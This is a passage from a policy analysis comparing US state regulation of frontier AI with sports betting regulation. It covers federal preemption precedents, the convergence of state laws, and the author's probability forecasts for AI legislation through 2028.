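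States can also confine a licensed sportsbook to their own territory, but they have no comparable control over a model, especially one that anyone can download. This makes a state licence for models harder to enforce and less useful.

National security concerns about AI have no real equivalent in sports betting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington security policy research center CSIS, describes how the administration's interest in frontier safety grew after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, then added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

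OpenAI's Chris Lehane argues that states should leave such work to federal experts, who have classified access and more technical capacity (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). OpenAI has an interest in facing one examiner instead of several, but Lehane is right about expertise. A state official without a security clearance could struggle to judge whether a model gives real help to someone building a weapon. Security concerns therefore make a federal AI law more likely than a federal betting law ever was.

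AI laws are easier to weaken because they don't raise tax revenue, though public sympathy can partly make up for this. California's "Adam's Law" on chatbots is named for a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT, so few politicians will want to campaign for its repeal. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that the law could set a national standard.

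The legal starting point mainly affects how many states act. AI companies don't need a statute to do business, so fewer states will probably pass frontier AI laws than passed betting laws.

A bet on a football game works much as it did in 2018, but a legal definition of the most capable AI models can become outdated in a few years. Critics of California's SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, feared that its computing-power threshold would eventually cover routine work and miss smaller models with dangerous abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors mandatory transparency for now because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency rules should last longer than technical limits, but their thresholds will still need revision.

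### What Congress did with earlier technologies

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), reviews how Congress handled earlier technologies. It finds that Congress usually preempts state law for one of three reasons: to stop conflicting rules from dividing a national industry, to restrain a single outlying state, or to use federal expertise. Congress rarely preempts state law without supplying a federal rule.

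Car emissions followed the first pattern. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and carmakers argued that its smog was a special case. They asked for a national standard only after New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits. Congress authorized federal rules in 1965. In 1967 it overrode state rules but let California seek permission to keep stricter limits, an arrangement carmakers could tolerate because it left them with no more than two standards.

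Vermont's law on genetically modified food is the main example of an outlier. The state passed a labeling requirement in 2014, and less than a month after it took effect, Congress replaced it with a much weaker federal rule. But Vermont was not really alone, since Connecticut and Maine had passed labeling laws that would take effect once enough other states passed their own, and about half the states had proposals pending.

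In the debate over nutrition labels, food companies wanted uniform labels, while state officials feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change. A federal AI law could likewise set a national reporting duty and let state attorneys general enforce it.

Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that preemption is most likely after state laws begin to conflict but before they become entrenched. State betting laws were already entrenched by the time Congress considered the SAFE Bet Act. Frontier AI may now be entering the period when preemption is most likely, though the three state laws are so alike that they conflict little.

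Congress eventually acted in most of these examples, so they make federal action look more common than it is. Data privacy, like betting, is a counterexample. Built In, a technology news site, cites California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 and Illinois's biometric privacy law of 2008 as cases in which states led. Congress considered several national privacy bills after California acted but had passed no comprehensive law by 2025. Most states that followed California borrowed more from Virginia's 2021 law, so states can converge on a model other than the first state's law.

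Driverless cars are a less settled case. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have let only federal regulators set rules for their design and performance, while leaving matters such as licensing and insurance to the states, but the Senate never passed it. The June 2026 House draft draws a similar line between AI development and use. Fu and Phillips-Robins think states have traditional advantages in regulating the deployment of driverless cars. Others believe state rules have slowed a technology that could save lives.

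These precedents make a limited federal law more likely than the sports betting comparison alone would suggest. They do not make broad preemption a sound forecast, since Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress rarely preempts state law across an entire policy area.

### The case against analogies

In an article carried by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that comparisons with older industries mislead people about AI. When the Supreme Court upheld California's pork rules, farmers could raise some pigs for California and the rest as they liked, but a developer cannot divide a model that way. Frazier and Thierer prefer a comparison with *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), in which the Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks because it disrupted a national transport network.

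Their best evidence concerns model training. They write that even the richest laboratories cannot afford to train a model to two standards, let alone fifty, and that a small change in training can alter a model's behavior for everyone. Their source for the cost claim is Thierer's own congressional testimony. Still, the claim is plausible for a rule that controls what goes into training, and it shows a weakness in the betting comparison, because FanDuel can obey Illinois law without changing anything for its customers in Michigan.

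The argument is much weaker against the laws that states have passed so far. A developer can write one safety framework for both California and New York without training a model twice. It can also add a warning or a filter to a finished chatbot. Frazier and Thierer accept that Congress could easily turn the New York and California requirements into federal ones, which would be hard if the two states' demands were incompatible. Their case supports a national rule on training more than it supports a general ban on state AI laws.

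### The case that state laws are converging

White House adviser David Sacks has complained of fifty states "going in fifty different directions." Hayden (2026) responds in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, by counting 276 AI-related laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them (12 percent), from 12 states, placed specific duties on those who develop or deploy AI. Another 82 concerned deepfakes, and 38 states had passed laws on them.

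The count shows that the patchwork is smaller than Sacks implies, but states that share a concern about children can still require different things of companies. Among Hayden's own examples, Texas requires age checks on some websites with tools for making sexual material, while the chatbot laws in California and New Hampshire require none.

The evidence is much better for frontier laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three enacted laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard. Hayden's memo, if anything, understates the agreement, because it describes the RAISE Act as banning models with unreasonable risks, a ban New York removed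 when it adopted California's text.

The duties that states agreed on were modest and close to what the leading companies already did, which helps to explain the agreement. CSIS compared six state bills with European rules, a voluntary international agreement and a proposal from Anthropic, and found that all of them called for a published safety framework, risk assessments and measures to reduce risk. More demanding ideas disappeared. For example, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included this.

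The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that mandatory rules cost a large laboratory almost nothing but could force a smaller one to build a new department. The revenue thresholds in New York's law and the June House draft address much of this objection, at least until a small company grows past them.

Agreement could still break down over outside checks. Illinois will require annual audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Massachusetts Senate has proposed going further by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The proposal has divided the largest companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

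Laws on particular uses of AI vary more between states. In 2026 California's legislature passed SB 947, which would stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire someone. Newsom had not signed or vetoed the bill by mid-September. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026) found no such ban in any other state. A national employer could face real differences between states even if frontier developers do not.

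### Eight forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities in this table are the author's judgement as of December 2026. Every forecast runs to December 31, 2028.

| Forecast | Probability | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress bars states from enforcing AI-specific laws on most AI development and use | 5% | Enactment of such a statute |
| Congress sets safety duties for frontier developers and displaces at least some state frontier laws | 25% | Enactment of a successor to the FRONTIER Act or a similar bill |
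| At least six states have enacted a frontier developer law | 50% | A count of signed laws that require a framework for catastrophic risks, including any that Congress later displaces |
| At least three-quarters of those laws share California's core duties | 85% | A comparison of their rules on published frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports |
| A state requires official approval of a frontier model's safety before release | 4% | A signed law that lets a state regulator refuse approval |
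| At least two states formally agree to share frontier incident reports | 15% | A published agreement, or laws that make the exchange routine |
| California, New York or Illinois changes a main duty in its frontier law within three years of signing it | 85% | A signed amendment, not counting New York's of March 2026 |
| A federal appeals court holds that an FTC or FCC action displaces a state law on AI developers | 3% | A ruling on that ground |

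**Federal preemption.** Congress has gone more than eight years since *Murphy* without passing a national betting law. Laplace's rule estimates a probability from such a record by adding one imaginary year with a law and one without. For eight years without a law, it gives a 1 in 10 chance of a law in the ninth year and a 2 in 11 chance, or 18 percent, of one within two years. One history cannot support a precise figure, but this is a reasonable starting point.

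Security concerns and industry demand raise the estimate for AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

The main obstacle is deciding what kind of preemption to enact. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, instead proposed "floor preemption," which would let states keep rules that protect people more than federal law. Illinois could then keep its audits even if Congress required none. That may satisfy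 Democrats, but it would give companies much less of the uniformity they want in exchange for accepting federal duties.

The narrower law therefore has an estimated 25 percent chance, somewhat above the betting baseline. Broad preemption has an estimated 5 percent chance because Democrats will control both chambers from January and the Senate has already voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium.

**The number of frontier laws.** Betting spread to 38 states in about six years. California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws within ten months, but no other state had followed by early December 2026. If states kept up the pace of three laws in the 15 months since September 2025, they would pass about five more by the end of 2028, for a total of eight. But frontier laws bring in no tax revenue and the existing ones already have national reach, so other states have less reason to pass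 their own. The central estimate is therefore six, with a likely range of four to ten.

Massachusetts will provide the first test. Its Senate put the evaluator requirement into an economic development bill, but the House version omits it. The bill dies unless both chambers agree by January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Michigan also has a frontier bill, but CSIS says it is not close to approval.

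Betting regulators shared the GLI-33 standard while their legislatures chose very different taxes and numbers of operators. AI laws will probably follow the same pattern, with a common core and local additions. The core is more secure than it was in betting because developers lobby for it. Lehane, for example, urges states to pass laws that mirror one another. The differences DLA Piper finds among existing AI laws are small compared with those among betting laws. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers but New York does not, and New York and Illinois allow higher fines for repeat violations.

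Outside audits are less likely to become part of the template. The author estimates a 35 percent chance that more than half of the frontier laws will require them by the end of 2028. For that to happen, California and New York would probably have to add them, or most of the new states would have to follow Illinois.

Every state with legal betting uses a licence or a contract to control who may take bets. AI companies don't need permission to enter the market, so this record doesn't suggest a high probability that a state will license AI models. New York has already dropped its ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks.

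Some measures come closer to a licence. DLA Piper notes that the Illinois law sets a condition large developers must meet before operating there, and The Next Web reports that Florida's attorney general has proposed criminal sanctions that include suspending an AI company. Suspension after a violation would not count as a licence, however, because a licence requires approval before release. If any American government gains the power to refuse a model, it will more likely be the federal government than a state.

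Competing sportsbooks share alerts because they lose money to cheats. State AI officials have no comparable reason to exchange incident reports, and confidentiality rules are a reason for them to be cautious. Even in sports betting, states did not build a common system for self-exclusion lists, which name people who have asked to be barred from gambling.

California, New York and Illinois may also see little need for an agreement, because a large developer that sells its model nationally will often have to report the same incident to each of them. An agreement would mainly help states without a frontier law, which have nothing to offer in return. Frazier and Thierer propose a standing federal and state working group on AI rules, which might eventually coordinate reports. Informal calls between attorneys general seem more likely than a published agreement before 2029.

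**Amendments.** States have made major changes to their AI laws sooner than to their betting laws, where such changes usually took more than three years. Tennessee repealed its betting data mandate and replaced its betting tax four years after passing its act, and New Jersey raised its tax seven years after its first legal bets. Colorado replaced its AI Act two years after passing it, and New York rewrote the RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it.

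The three years after signing end in September 2028 for California, December 2028 for New York and 2029 for Illinois. At least one of the three states will probably have changed a main duty by the end of 2028, since the technology will change and each legislature will have two more years to act. The author puts the chance that at least one of them adds a duty at about two in three. California is the most likely to do so, and its governor had already signed other bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September 2026.

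**Preemption by an agency.** Kalshi's win in one appeals court shows that judges may let an existing federal statute override state betting law. The effort to override state AI laws has a much weaker basis. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a statement that conflicting federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act, which Colorado had already replaced. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

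For this forecast to come true, the FTC would have to finish its statement, a company or the Justice Department would have to rely on it against a law still in force, and an appeals court would have to agree, all within about two years. The Justice Department could more easily win a case on other grounds, such as free speech, but such a win would not fulfill the forecast.
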